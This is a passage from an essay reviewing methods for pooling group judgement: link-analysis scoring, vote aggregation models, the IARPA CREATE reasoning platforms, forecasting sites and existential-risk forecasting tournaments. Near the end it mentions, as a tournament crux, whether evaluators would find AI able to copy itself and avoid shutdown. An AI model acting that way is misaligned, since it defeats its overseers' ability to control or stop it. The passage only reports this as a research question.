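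Lempel and Moran (2000) observed this on the real web and called it the "tightly knit community" effect in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*. They ran HITS on 4,539 pages collected for the query "movies", and the top 30 results were all pages of Microsoft's MSN network. A set of Microsoft city guides linked to nearly all of them, while most other pages in the collection almost never did. The effect can also favour one side of a dispute. For the query "abortion", the top ten HITS results all opposed abortion, while Lempel and Moran's alternative, SALSA, gave six results that favoured abortion rights and four that opposed abortion.

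When the whole network is connected, SALSA's authority score is proportional to a page's number of incoming links. In the example, a single honest vote for a false entry would therefore put the true entries ahead by about four to three. Kleinberg suggested another remedy, counting no more than about four to eight links from one domain to any page. *Downweighting Tightly Knit Communities in World Wide Web Rankings* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2003) reduces the weight of links from what appears to be a large cluster. These remedies make collusion harder, but a cap on domains depends on knowing which pages have the same owner. Lempel and Moran had removed links within each domain, and the Microsoft pages still won because the city guides used a different domain name. Reducing the weight of clusters could also penalise specialists who agree because they know the subject.

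### Is truth an attractor?

The hypothesis in the LessWrong series is that truth is an "attractor" in a store with this kind of scoring, meaning a state the system tends to move towards. Kleinberg's proof shows that the scores have an attractor, but the scores depend only on who backed what. If every true entry in the example above were false and every false one true, the scores would be the same. The attractor is therefore the densest pattern of agreement, which may or may not be the truth.

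The series also needs votes against an entry and scores that are probabilities, and HITS has neither. Without votes against an entry, Harry's objection to the notebook's screen resolution would have no effect. If these votes are added as −1, reversing every sign in a stable set of scores gives another set that fits the votes equally well, in which the accepted entries are false and the trusted voters are unreliable. Only the starting scores determine which set HITS produces. The scores aren't probabilities because they depend on the number of entries. Each false entry ends at 0.5 only because there are four of them, and with nine the figure would be 0.33.

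The TruthFinder algorithm is meant to produce probabilities. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), it defines a source's trustworthiness as the average confidence in its claims, and assumes a claim is wrong only if all its sources are wrong. Two sources with a trustworthiness of 80% thus give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A contradictory claim backed by two equally trustworthy sources also gets 96%. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, point out that such scores for competing claims don't add up to 1 and are hard to correct.

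No formula can reliably find the truth from votes alone if one person can create unlimited accounts. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many false accounts to outvote honest contributors. With enough accounts, the attacker can duplicate the honest community's entire voting pattern, with a false entry for every true one and a fake voter for every real one. An algorithm that looks only at the pattern of votes must then give each false entry the same score as its true counterpart, and one more fake account may be enough to put the false entries ahead.

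Agreement becomes evidence of truth under stronger assumptions. If contributors examine separate evidence, the truth is the most likely reason for them to agree. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time on a question with five possible answers, and their errors are independent and evenly spread. They will agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 2% of the time. Someone also has to check a sample of entries against reality, by measuring a screen or waiting for a forecast to come due, so that the system can tell reliable voters from voters who merely agree with one another. Finally, accounts have to be hard enough to get that an attacker can't create a mirror image of the honest voters, and no account should gain influence just by adding more entries. Under these conditions, truth could well be an attractor in the sense the series intends, because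 people would correct their votes as they checked, as Harry did once George had looked at the web page.

The series defends its approach with the consensus theory of truth, which defines truth by agreement in an ideal discussion. This is about right for some entries. Whether a three-wheeled vehicle counts as a "passenger car" depends largely on how people use the term. The theory also reflects the fact that people can only test a belief by gathering more evidence and hearing more objections, so agreement that survives a fair and thorough discussion deserves weight. But bribery, bloc voting and fake accounts, which an ideal discussion excludes, can affect a count of actual votes. Defining truth as whatever the algorithm scores at 100% would make the hypothesis correct by definition, and the colluders' entries could then count as true. Jury theorems need a correct answer that doesn't depend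 on the vote. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a society could create such an answer by agreement, for instance on a moral question, as long as it does so before the group decides.

Pooling votes also requires deciding whose consensus the scores should reflect. Richardson, Agrawal and Domingos argue in *Trust Management for the Semantic Web* against giving each source one global credibility value, because trust is subjective. Bridging, which ranks contributions by the approval they get from people who usually disagree, is another way to stop a single dense bloc from deciding the scores.

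### Estimating each contributor's errors

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that makes no use of popularity as such. It treats the true answers as unknown quantities and estimates how often each contributor mistakes one answer for another. Let eₖ(j, l) be the probability that contributor k answers l when the truth is j, and let pⱼ be the share of questions whose true answer is j. Then, for a given question,

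P(truth is j, given the votes) ∝ pⱼ × Πₖ eₖ(j, lₖ),

where lₖ is the answer that k gave and the product runs over everyone who voted. The computer starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority's. It estimates each contributor's error rates from that guess, uses the formula to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that Maria is right 90% of the time and votes "yes", while Tom and Li are each right 60% of the time and vote "no". If both answers are equally likely beforehand, Maria's vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other two votes each divide them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The final odds are 4 to 1, so "yes" is 80% likely to be true even though most people voted "no". Unlike HITS, the method can also use votes from people who are usually wrong, because a "no" from someone who is right 10% of the time is good evidence for "yes".

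Pasternack and Roth tested simpler models of this kind, some with a single honesty score for each source, as well as more elaborate ones. Their models could outperform the best HITS-style algorithms on city populations, book authors, stock predictions and forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions. The models could also include answers already known to be true, so that a few checked entries improve the estimates for the rest.

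The method works only if contributors answer many of the same questions, their errors are independent given the truth, and their error rates stay about the same from one question to the next. There must also be a reason to believe that most contributors do better than chance, because "everyone is right 80% of the time" fits a set of yes-or-no votes exactly as well as "everyone is wrong 80% of the time". Collusion violates the independence condition. Suppose five honest people are each right 70% of the time, and three colluders always vote together without regard to the truth. Under the model, the colluders could be three poor voters who happen to match on every question, or three people who are never wrong. The second explanation fits the votes about 3.6 times better per question on average, so with enough questions the model estimates that the colluders are always right and the honest voters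 are no better than chance.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting by past performance is no help on a single question with no track record, when most people hold the same misconception. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for this case in 2017. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. On a yes-or-no question, the method chooses the answer a for which

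(actual share of votes for a) − (average predicted share for a)

is positive, meaning that the answer is more popular than people expected.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think it is because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people vote "yes", and 90% would have done so if Philadelphia were the capital. People who aren't sure should predict a "yes" vote between these two figures, perhaps 80% on average. The method chooses "no" because it gets more votes than predicted (35% against 20%), while "yes" gets fewer (65% against 80%). The minority who know about Harrisburg also know that most people don't, which lowers the average prediction for "no".

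The proof requires a large group of people who answer honestly and reason well about probabilities. They must also share an understanding of how the group would vote if each answer were true, and the true answer must get more votes than it would if it were false. People can predict reasonably well what others believe about famous cities, but they know much less about how experts would vote on a new AI risk if it were real and if it were not, so their predictions could lead the method to a wrong answer. Colluders can also cheat by voting for an answer and predicting that almost nobody will choose it. Prelec's related work on paying people for honest reports belongs to the theory of incentives.

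### When discussion makes a group less accurate

All of these methods treat votes as given, but in an argument map or a wiki people also change one another's minds. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes deliberation as sharing sources, which gives each person a broader range of evidence but also makes people's judgements more alike. Whether the group gains depends on which evidence its members share.

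*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models this with a fixed pool of evidence about two options, where the better option has more evidence in its favour. Each person draws k items at random, and votes for the option that more of them support. Anyone who disagrees with the majority then publishes all their evidence for their own side, everyone takes it into account, and the group votes again. This continues until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to publish.

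In their small example, five items favour option A and four favour B. Three people draw three items each, and A wins the first vote by two to one. The dissenter then publishes two items for B, which convinces the other two, and the group unanimously chooses B, the worse option. A's supporters never publish the evidence that would have prevented this, because they were winning and had no reason to.

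Bauer and Haret prove that this is the normal outcome in a very large group whose members start with little evidence. With 60 items for A and 40 for B, their theorem gives these results for odd values of k:

| Items each person has seen | What happens in a very large group |
|---|---|
| Up to 39 | A wins the first vote, then everyone switches to B |
| 41 to 63 | A wins, then B, then A for good |
| 69 to 79 | A wins and stays ahead |
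| 81 or more | Everyone prefers A from the start |

If people have seen 21 items each, about 85% of them start out right. The other 15% together hold all 40 items for B and publish them. Nobody has more than 21 items for A, so everyone who favored A switches to B, and the discussion ends because no dissenters are left. A vote without discussion would have been correct. The recovery in the second row also needs an enormous group. When people have seen 51 items each, only about one in 50,000 starts with more than 40 items for A and can keep arguing for it.

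Bauer and Haret think the first row may be the most realistic, since few people study 40% of the evidence before forming an opinion. Their simulations suggest that one way to avoid the outcome in that row is to make evidence for the better option somewhat harder to find. That option's supporters then start as the minority and publish what they know.

People in the model never lie, give every item equal weight and cannot reject evidence, so its exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real website. Its main design lesson is still useful, because under the LessWrong proposal the dissenter is also asked for the argument. If the majority in the model also had to publish its evidence, all 100 items would become public and a large group would choose A.

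## Controlled experiments on groups reasoning with structured tools

Some software requires every member of a group to show their reasoning, including those in the majority. A US intelligence programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) funded experiments on whether such tools help real people.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, invited proposals for its CREATE program in 2016. Intelligence analysts typically work alone and without special tools. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they produced reports on weapons of mass destruction that official inquiries later condemned as poorly reasoned. IARPA funded four academic teams to build online platforms where groups could reason better.

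According to Wright (2020), in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, each platform in IARPA's CREATE program had to produce written reports that judges could score and include at least one structured analytic technique, meaning a set procedure for working through evidence. Each platform also had to draw on a crowd, although this was optional in the first phase. IARPA planned three phases over four and a half years, with targets for the improvement in reasoning of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations. CREATE never reached the third phase, and according to IARPA it ended in February 2020.

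### How BARD works

One of the four platforms, BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), came from Monash University in Australia and several British universities. It combines Bayesian networks with the Delphi method, in which people give their judgements anonymously, see one another's answers and may then revise their own.

Users of a Bayesian network enter a table of probabilities for each variable in the graph, and the software calculates what those beliefs and the evidence together imply. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), the report of the main trial, compares this to using a calculator. The software prevents mistakes in combining beliefs but can't correct a false belief.

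*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the training course. Olympic officials test a swimmer, Sam, for performance-enhancing drugs. Past tests suggest that 1% of swimmers take them. The test is positive for 95% of athletes who cheat and for 2% of those who don't. Sam's first and second samples both test positive. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking M879, a permitted medicine that can also cause a positive result.

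| What the officials know | Probability that Sam cheated |
|---|---|
| She is a swimmer | 1% |
| Her first sample is positive | 32% |
| Her second sample is positive too | 96% |
| She was taking M879 | 49% |

Sam's odds of being a cheat start at 1 to 99. Each positive result multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which gives about 0.48 to 1 after the first sample and 23 to 1 after the second. M879 is another possible cause of the positive results, so it makes cheating less likely, an effect psychologists call "explaining away". The final figure implies that an innocent swimmer on M879 would test positive about 10% of the time, so each result multiplies the odds by only about 10, and after both results the odds are roughly even.

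People find it hard to make an adjustment of the right size. It is tempting to say that the medicine clears Sam completely, or that two positive tests settle the matter whatever she was taking. The second mistake also involves "dependent evidence": a second test adds less when the same thing could have fooled both. (The rules in the example require a 98% probability for a ban, so Sam would have escaped one even without the medicine.)

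A BARD team works through a problem in six steps: explore the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, enter the probabilities, test the network on particular scenarios and write a report. At each step, members work alone first and can't see anyone else's attempt until they publish their own. They can then discuss the attempts, revise them or return to an earlier step. One member acts as facilitator and may combine the best parts into a group version. For the report, the software supplies headings and drafts sentences about what the network implies.

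In a traditional Delphi exercise, the facilitator collects everyone's answers and summarises them between rounds. BARD has no rounds, so nobody has to wait for the others. But members see one another's work directly, which may bring back some of the social pressure that Delphi is meant to remove.

### The BARD trial

BARD's developers recruited participants through Monash University's social media, student organisations and psychology department. Of the 256 people who began, the researchers randomly assigned 58 to work alone with Google's office software and 198 to 25 BARD teams of six to nine members. Everyone earned vouchers for taking part, with a bonus for completing every session. BARD users had two hours of online training. The people working alone studied IARPA's guide to good reasoning and could attend seminars on pen-and-paper probability methods that were enough to solve every problem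 exactly.

Participants worked on three problems over five weeks. The second and third each took two weeks, with new evidence in the second week. Six markers checked the reports against lists of correct answers and of observations that a sound justification should include. Nobody told the markers which reports came from BARD, but the layout could reveal this. The researchers therefore disguised 30 reports to look like the other group's, and found no sign that the format affected the scores.

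| Problem | Main difficulty | Teams analysed | Individuals analysed | Effect (Glass's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | Introductory | 25 | 44 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Explaining away | 23 | 29 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Dependent evidence | 21 | 23 | 1.4 |

Glass's delta is an effect size standardised by the spread of the control group's scores alone, here the individuals' scores. On average, teams earned 41% of the available points and individuals 17%. Both figures are low partly because the marking lists included many observations that people with the right answer might not bother to write down. All three effects exceed 1.0, IARPA's final target, but the problems were simpler than those IARPA had in mind for that stage.

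About half the participants in each group had dropped out by the end. Most teams survived because they could still submit a report after losing members, and they averaged about five active members each week. One in five team reports was a single member's draft, which the software submitted automatically because the facilitator had not submitted one. *Individuals vs. BARD* argues that dropping out probably didn't inflate the results. When weaker participants leave, the average score among people working alone rises, but a team's report may change little because those members had less influence on it.

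The developers also expected BARD's advantage to grow in the second week of each two-week problem, when there were more variables to track. It grew slightly for Kernel Error and did not change detectably for Cyberattack. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that BARD helps more as problems get harder, which is one of the main reasons to want it.

### Teams against individuals, on problems with answers

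The trial compared teams that had BARD with individuals who didn't, so its result combines the benefit of the software with the benefit of having more people. As a rough estimate, if five people each wrote a report alone with ordinary software and their scores were normally distributed, the best report would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A group wouldn't always pick the best report, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of an effect of 1.4.

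IARPA chose the comparison because analysts normally work alone. It suits an agency deciding whether to change its usual practice, but is less useful to a group choosing between BARD and a shared document. The developers thought it "highly unlikely" that groups with Google Docs would have beaten BARD groups on these problems, but they did not test this.

The researchers also wrote or chose the problems, which they describe as ideally suited to Bayesian networks. Each problem stated the exact probabilities needed, so participants had to work out how the figures fitted together, as in Sam's case, but never had to decide whether the 2% error rate was right. People who disagree about a question such as whether a new AI model would help someone build a weapon mostly disagree about figures of that sort. The trial did not test BARD's features for collecting and combining uncertain estimates.

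### Separating the network from the group

Two other experiments tested the two halves of BARD separately. In the first, by Cruz and colleagues, individuals used SoloBARD, a version without social features. They earned 48% of the available points on three problems, including Kernel Error and Cyberattack, while a control group with Microsoft Word and IARPA's general advice earned 32%. The effect size was 0.8, or 1.4 when the researchers counted only answers to explicit questions, not justifications. Because people in both groups worked alone, this is good evidence that building a network helps a person reason about problems of this kind.

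The evidence that teamwork adds to this gain is weaker. *Individuals vs. BARD* points out that the average effect for BARD teams, 1.7, was double the effect for solo users. But the teams earned a smaller share of the points than the solo users (41% against 48%). The effect was larger for teams because people working without BARD scored only 17% in the team trial, compared with 32% in the solo trial. The solo experiment took place in a laboratory in London, with bonuses for good performance and possibly more able participants. Such differences make the effects as hard to compare as the scores.

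Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues, in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, tested whether sharing and rating models helps a group get the structure right. Participants chose the variables and arrows for two problems but did not enter probabilities. They then saw six other people's models for each problem, rated them on a seven-point scale and could revise their own. Both the revised models and the top-rated ones were closer to the correct structure than the first attempts, with effects between 0.5 and 1.3. Picking the top-rated model worked better than asking people to revise, and it seemed quicker and easier. A wiki could apply this by collecting several complete versions of an entry and asking contributors to rate them, although rating alone can only select from the versions already written.

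Similar people had made the six models earlier, and the researchers had selected which ones to show, but the participants believed the models came from members of their own group. The experiment is therefore evidence that seeing and rating alternatives helps an individual, but a live group would first have to produce six models worth looking at.

### The independent test

All of these results come from BARD's own developers. IARPA had planned to test all four platforms independently. In 2018, Pursuit's *crowdsourcing security intelligence* described the upcoming test as rigorous and large-scale, run by a US-based team. The evaluators intended to compare each platform with individuals using Google's office software, and relied on many volunteers who received no significant payment. So many volunteers dropped out across all platforms that the evaluators stopped early without any statistically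 useful data. Dropout during training was roughly proportional to its length.

BARD's developers had also seen high dropout in their pilot studies, where up to half the participants left each week. At that rate, about 3% would remain after five weeks. For the main trial they paid participants, made teams meet online at fixed times and added live seminars, and weekly losses fell to about 10%. Because they made these changes together, the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payments.

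IARPA worried less about dropouts than an open project would have to. It planned to make the platforms optional for analysts and expected those who disliked them to return to their usual methods. An agency can do this because its analysts are paid to write reports whichever tool they use. A public knowledge base that loses most of its volunteers during training may have nobody left to write entries. Recruitment is also difficult. When researchers emailed 4,179 people in one CREATE team's volunteer pool about an exercise in early 2019, 233 agreed to take part.

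### SWARM

That pool belonged to SWARM (Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling), the University of Melbourne's platform. SWARM gives its users much more freedom than BARD. Members appear under animal names such as quokka46, share sources, chat and write competing reports on the same problem. They rate one another's reports on qualities such as logic, evidence and attention to alternatives, and the team develops the best one into its final report. The developers call this method "contending analyses". Project co-leader Tim van Gelder told GCN (2017), a trade publication for government technology staff, that the aim was a well-reasoned analysis rather than a consensus.

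Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* describes teams of 5 to 50 people in which a small core does most of the writing while others find sources, comment or edit. As on Wikipedia, people with only a few minutes to spare can contribute, without having to learn probability theory or complete a full analysis.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports a large trial with professional analysts. Groups using SWARM produced better-reasoned reports than analysts using their organisations' normal tools and methods (Cohen's d = 1.37). Cohen's d divides the difference between the groups' averages by their combined spread, so this figure isn't exactly comparable with BARD's. On its own website, Hunt Lab gives the gain as more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions" and says this was why IARPA chose SWARM as the only platform to continue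 into the second phase.

The SWARM trial is more realistic than BARD's in one important way, because its participants were professionals and it compared the results with how they normally work. Its measure of success is less direct, since it concerns how well a report was reasoned, while BARD's markers could check a report against the correct probabilities. Correctness is hard to score on more lifelike material, such as the cases in a contest the SWARM team announced in 2018. According to the University of Melbourne's *SWARM 2018 Challenge*, teams would investigate fictional cases such as who had fired a missile or carried out a bombing. A careful, clear report on such a case can still name the wrong culprit.

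Reasoning scores also depend on who gives them. The official US standards for intelligence reports, which CREATE's platforms were supposed to help analysts meet, rest on the assumption that markers can apply them consistently. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports two controlled experiments that found limits on how reliably people can do so. The paper also identifies a second assumption behind the standards, that better reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. If that is only partly true, a gain of 1.37 in reasoning could bring a much smaller gain in accuracy.

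### TRACE and the problem of rigid methods

Syracuse University led a third CREATE platform, TRACE (Trackable Reasoning and Analysis for Collaboration and Evaluation). In *TRACE*, Xia, Østerlund and colleagues call the platform's approach "stigmergic", a term from biology for the way ants coordinate by leaving trails. Contributors leave visible traces of their work, such as notes and highlights, and others respond to these, so nobody has to assign tasks.

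TRACE's developers recruited American graduates through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and compared three ways of working on a case. Some participants had no special help, some followed a technique with steps in a fixed order, and some used TRACE, which let them move between tasks as they liked. The participants using TRACE produced the highest-quality reasoning. The experiment tested the tool's guidance more than the crowd. In 2019, *Crowd-Enhanced Technologies for Improving Reasoning and Solving Complex Problems*, by Folkestad, Østerlund and colleagues, still described experiments on the stigmergic features as future work.

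The fixed sequence's weak results fit with other evidence that structure alone does not guarantee better reasoning. This evidence comes from research on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a well-known technique in which analysts list the possible explanations and check each item of evidence against all of them. In a 2018 experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, intelligence analysts who were told to use it gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities than analysts with no such instructions. They were also less likely to use relevant base rates, which in Sam's case would mean ignoring how few swimmers cheat.

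BARD has a fixed set of steps too, although users can go back and forth between them. It probably did better because its software performs the calculation people get wrong, whereas someone who fills in a table of hypotheses still has to weigh the evidence in their head. SWARM instead helps by giving the team several finished analyses to choose from, much as Bolger and colleagues' participants could choose among models. If so, the two platforms would suit different jobs, since BARD needs a problem that people can break down into variables and probabilities, while SWARM needs enough willing writers to produce real alternatives.

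### From trials to the workplace

In his thesis, Wright studied SWARM as an everyday tool, first in a small pilot inside an Australian government workplace and then in a competition between teams from the public and from intelligence organisations. He found that the platform supported most aspects of teamwork but had weaknesses in accountability, efficiency and communication. He concluded that technical and cultural obstacles hindered its adoption for regular work, and that it was more immediately useful for training analysts.

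SWARM's best-known use was outside intelligence. In April 2020, roughly 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities used it to analyse ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Within three weeks they delivered a report, "Roadmap to Recovery", to the country's health minister and chief medical officer. IARPA presents this as an example of CREATE's value. It is evidence that busy experts will use such a platform when the question is urgent and someone important is waiting for the answer. No other group worked on the same question without SWARM, so nobody can say whether it improved the advice.

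### Argument maps

Argument maps are simpler than Bayesian networks because they need no probabilities. Most of the numerical evidence for them in the CREATE literature concerns students. *Individuals vs. BARD* cites a 2007 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Alvarez Ortiz. In it, a one-semester university course that used argument mapping raised scores on critical thinking tests by, at best, about 0.6 standard deviations compared with other courses.

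That is a substantial gain for one semester, but it is a gain in what a student can do alone after months of practice. It doesn't show that giving a committee a map will improve its decision. The committee's members may have had no practice, and their difficulty may be that they want different things. The course also included teaching and exercises, which a website for the general public would lack.

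Several websites let groups build argument maps. On Kialo, which is popular in education, users build a tree of arguments for and against a claim. MIT's Deliberatorium and BCause, from the Open University in Britain, organise a discussion into questions, possible answers and the arguments for and against each answer. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compares Kialo, BCause and five other platforms by their features. It argues that labelling each contribution by its role makes a discussion clearer and more rational, and shows where the group agrees and disagrees. Those benefits are plausible, and people may value them for their own sake, but even a group that fully understands its disagreement can make a bad decision.

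The newest part of BCause uses an AI model to reduce the labour of building a map. The model reads a meeting transcript and picks out the questions, answers and arguments. A person reviews and corrects the result, then approves where each item goes in the existing online discussion. People who would never fill in a form can contribute by talking, which might prevent some of the losses that ended IARPA's test. The developers designed these features after five workshops with 35 people from civic organisations, whose main concerns included ensuring that all voices are heard and that people can see how a discussion led to its outcome. Such workshops are a good way to learn what users want, but measuring a map's effect would require comparing groups that have the map with groups that discuss the same question in an ordinary forum.

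### A randomised trial of online discussion

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for a different sort of tool, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which structures how a group talks but doesn't produce an argument map. It hosts spoken video discussions in groups of about eight to 15, and software moderates them by managing the queue of speakers, encouraging quiet people to speak and moving the group through its agenda. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

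*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland in which Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A second trial, in Nepal, used an audio-only version and had mostly the same result, despite more technical difficulties.

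The trials found no evidence that a special platform makes discussion more effective. Organisers can hold discussions without paying for travel, venues and trained moderators and expect opinions to move about as much. The trials can't show whether opinions moved in the right direction, because participants discussed public policy questions that had no answer key.

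## Forecasting platforms: collective judgement scored against events

Events eventually settle most questions on forecasting platforms, whereas the trials of online discussion in Finland and Nepal had no correct answers to score against. Nobody knows the answer when people enter their probabilities, so it can't influence the forecasters or the researchers who score them. After events settle a question, researchers can score each person's forecast and the group's combined forecast. This is the cleanest test of collective judgement available, although it works only for questions that events can settle.

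### How a platform turns many forecasts into one

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, a website covering subjects from elections to artificial intelligence. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, every question has specific rules for deciding the outcome, and the site encourages people to explain their reasoning in the comments. Metaculus' main output is the Community Prediction, a median of the forecasts in which newer ones count for more. In one version of the formula, the site numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n.

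Suppose five people forecast whether a parliament will pass a bill this year, and the government announces its support after the third forecast.

| | Oldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40% | 60% | 55% | 80% | 70% |
| Weight (e^√n) | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Share of total weight | 9% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

The ordinary median is 60%. To find the weighted median, the site sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their shares until the total passes half. The running total is 9% at the forecast of 40%, 29% at 55%, 43% at 60% and 75% at 70%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. The two people who forecast after the announcement raised it without the others having to revise their forecasts.

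Metaculus also developed a second formula, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, or pushes it away from 50%. This can help when forecasters have different evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, then together the two pieces justify odds of (7/3)², or 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 70%. But if both people had read the same article, 70% would be correct, so the right size of push depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Too large a push makes the forecast less accurate, since moving from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't.

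Across Metaculus as a whole, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the simpler median. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives Brier scores of 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the median, though the gap was larger in some categories, including artificial intelligence.

In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. Someone who thinks the true figure is 75% expects to gain 13 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy. Most markets use a continuous double auction, in which traders post the prices at which they would buy or sell, and a trade occurs when two offers meet. Buying uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises until no seller will accept what buyers are willing to pay.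 Traders who bet more have more influence on the price, which makes it more accurate if they also know more.

### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 to 2015. The project took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored before CREATE. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some volunteer forecasters to about an hour of probability training and some to teams. Tetlock later reported that training improved accuracy by about 10% and that teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

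The project then put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into separate teams and called them superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

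The project also compared asking people for probabilities with having them bet. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to "prediction polls", in which they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market ranked traders by earnings, and the polls ranked people by Brier score.

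In both seasons the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market when an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest in the early months of long-running questions. Tetlock told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that in theory markets should always win because they are the most efficient way to pool what a crowd knows.

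Market prices can also leave out information that traders have. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than prices alone. Who makes the forecasts may matter more than which system they use. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that small crowds of elite forecasters did better than large crowds of ordinary ones.

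The 23% advantage for teams is the best available measure of what sharing reasons adds, because people were assigned to teams at random. It probably overstates the effect of the reasons themselves, since teammates also shared news, divided up the research and may have tried harder with others watching. The statistics were still needed alongside discussion, as the forecasts that beat the market came from teams and then went through the algorithm. A knowledge base that collects only arguments or only numbers would therefore lose part of the benefit.

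### Four months of argument about extinction

Most of the project's questions were resolved within months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried the same methods on the questions with the highest stakes and longest timelines in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, biological, nuclear and other risks. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and those who persuaded others earned money.

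The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had changed the other's views much.

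The format may have been partly to blame. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh in their mind. Another wanted live calls because comment threads seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

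FRI removed several of these obstacles in a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, read material and discussed it online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

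| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

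These results weaken the case that a better argument map would settle the dispute, because each group could already summarise the other's arguments well. They differed in their starting assumptions and in how far they trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They also agreed more about the distant future, with the sceptics seeing a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years and the worried group 40%.

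### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had advanced faster than either group expected, as FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. These are the average probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
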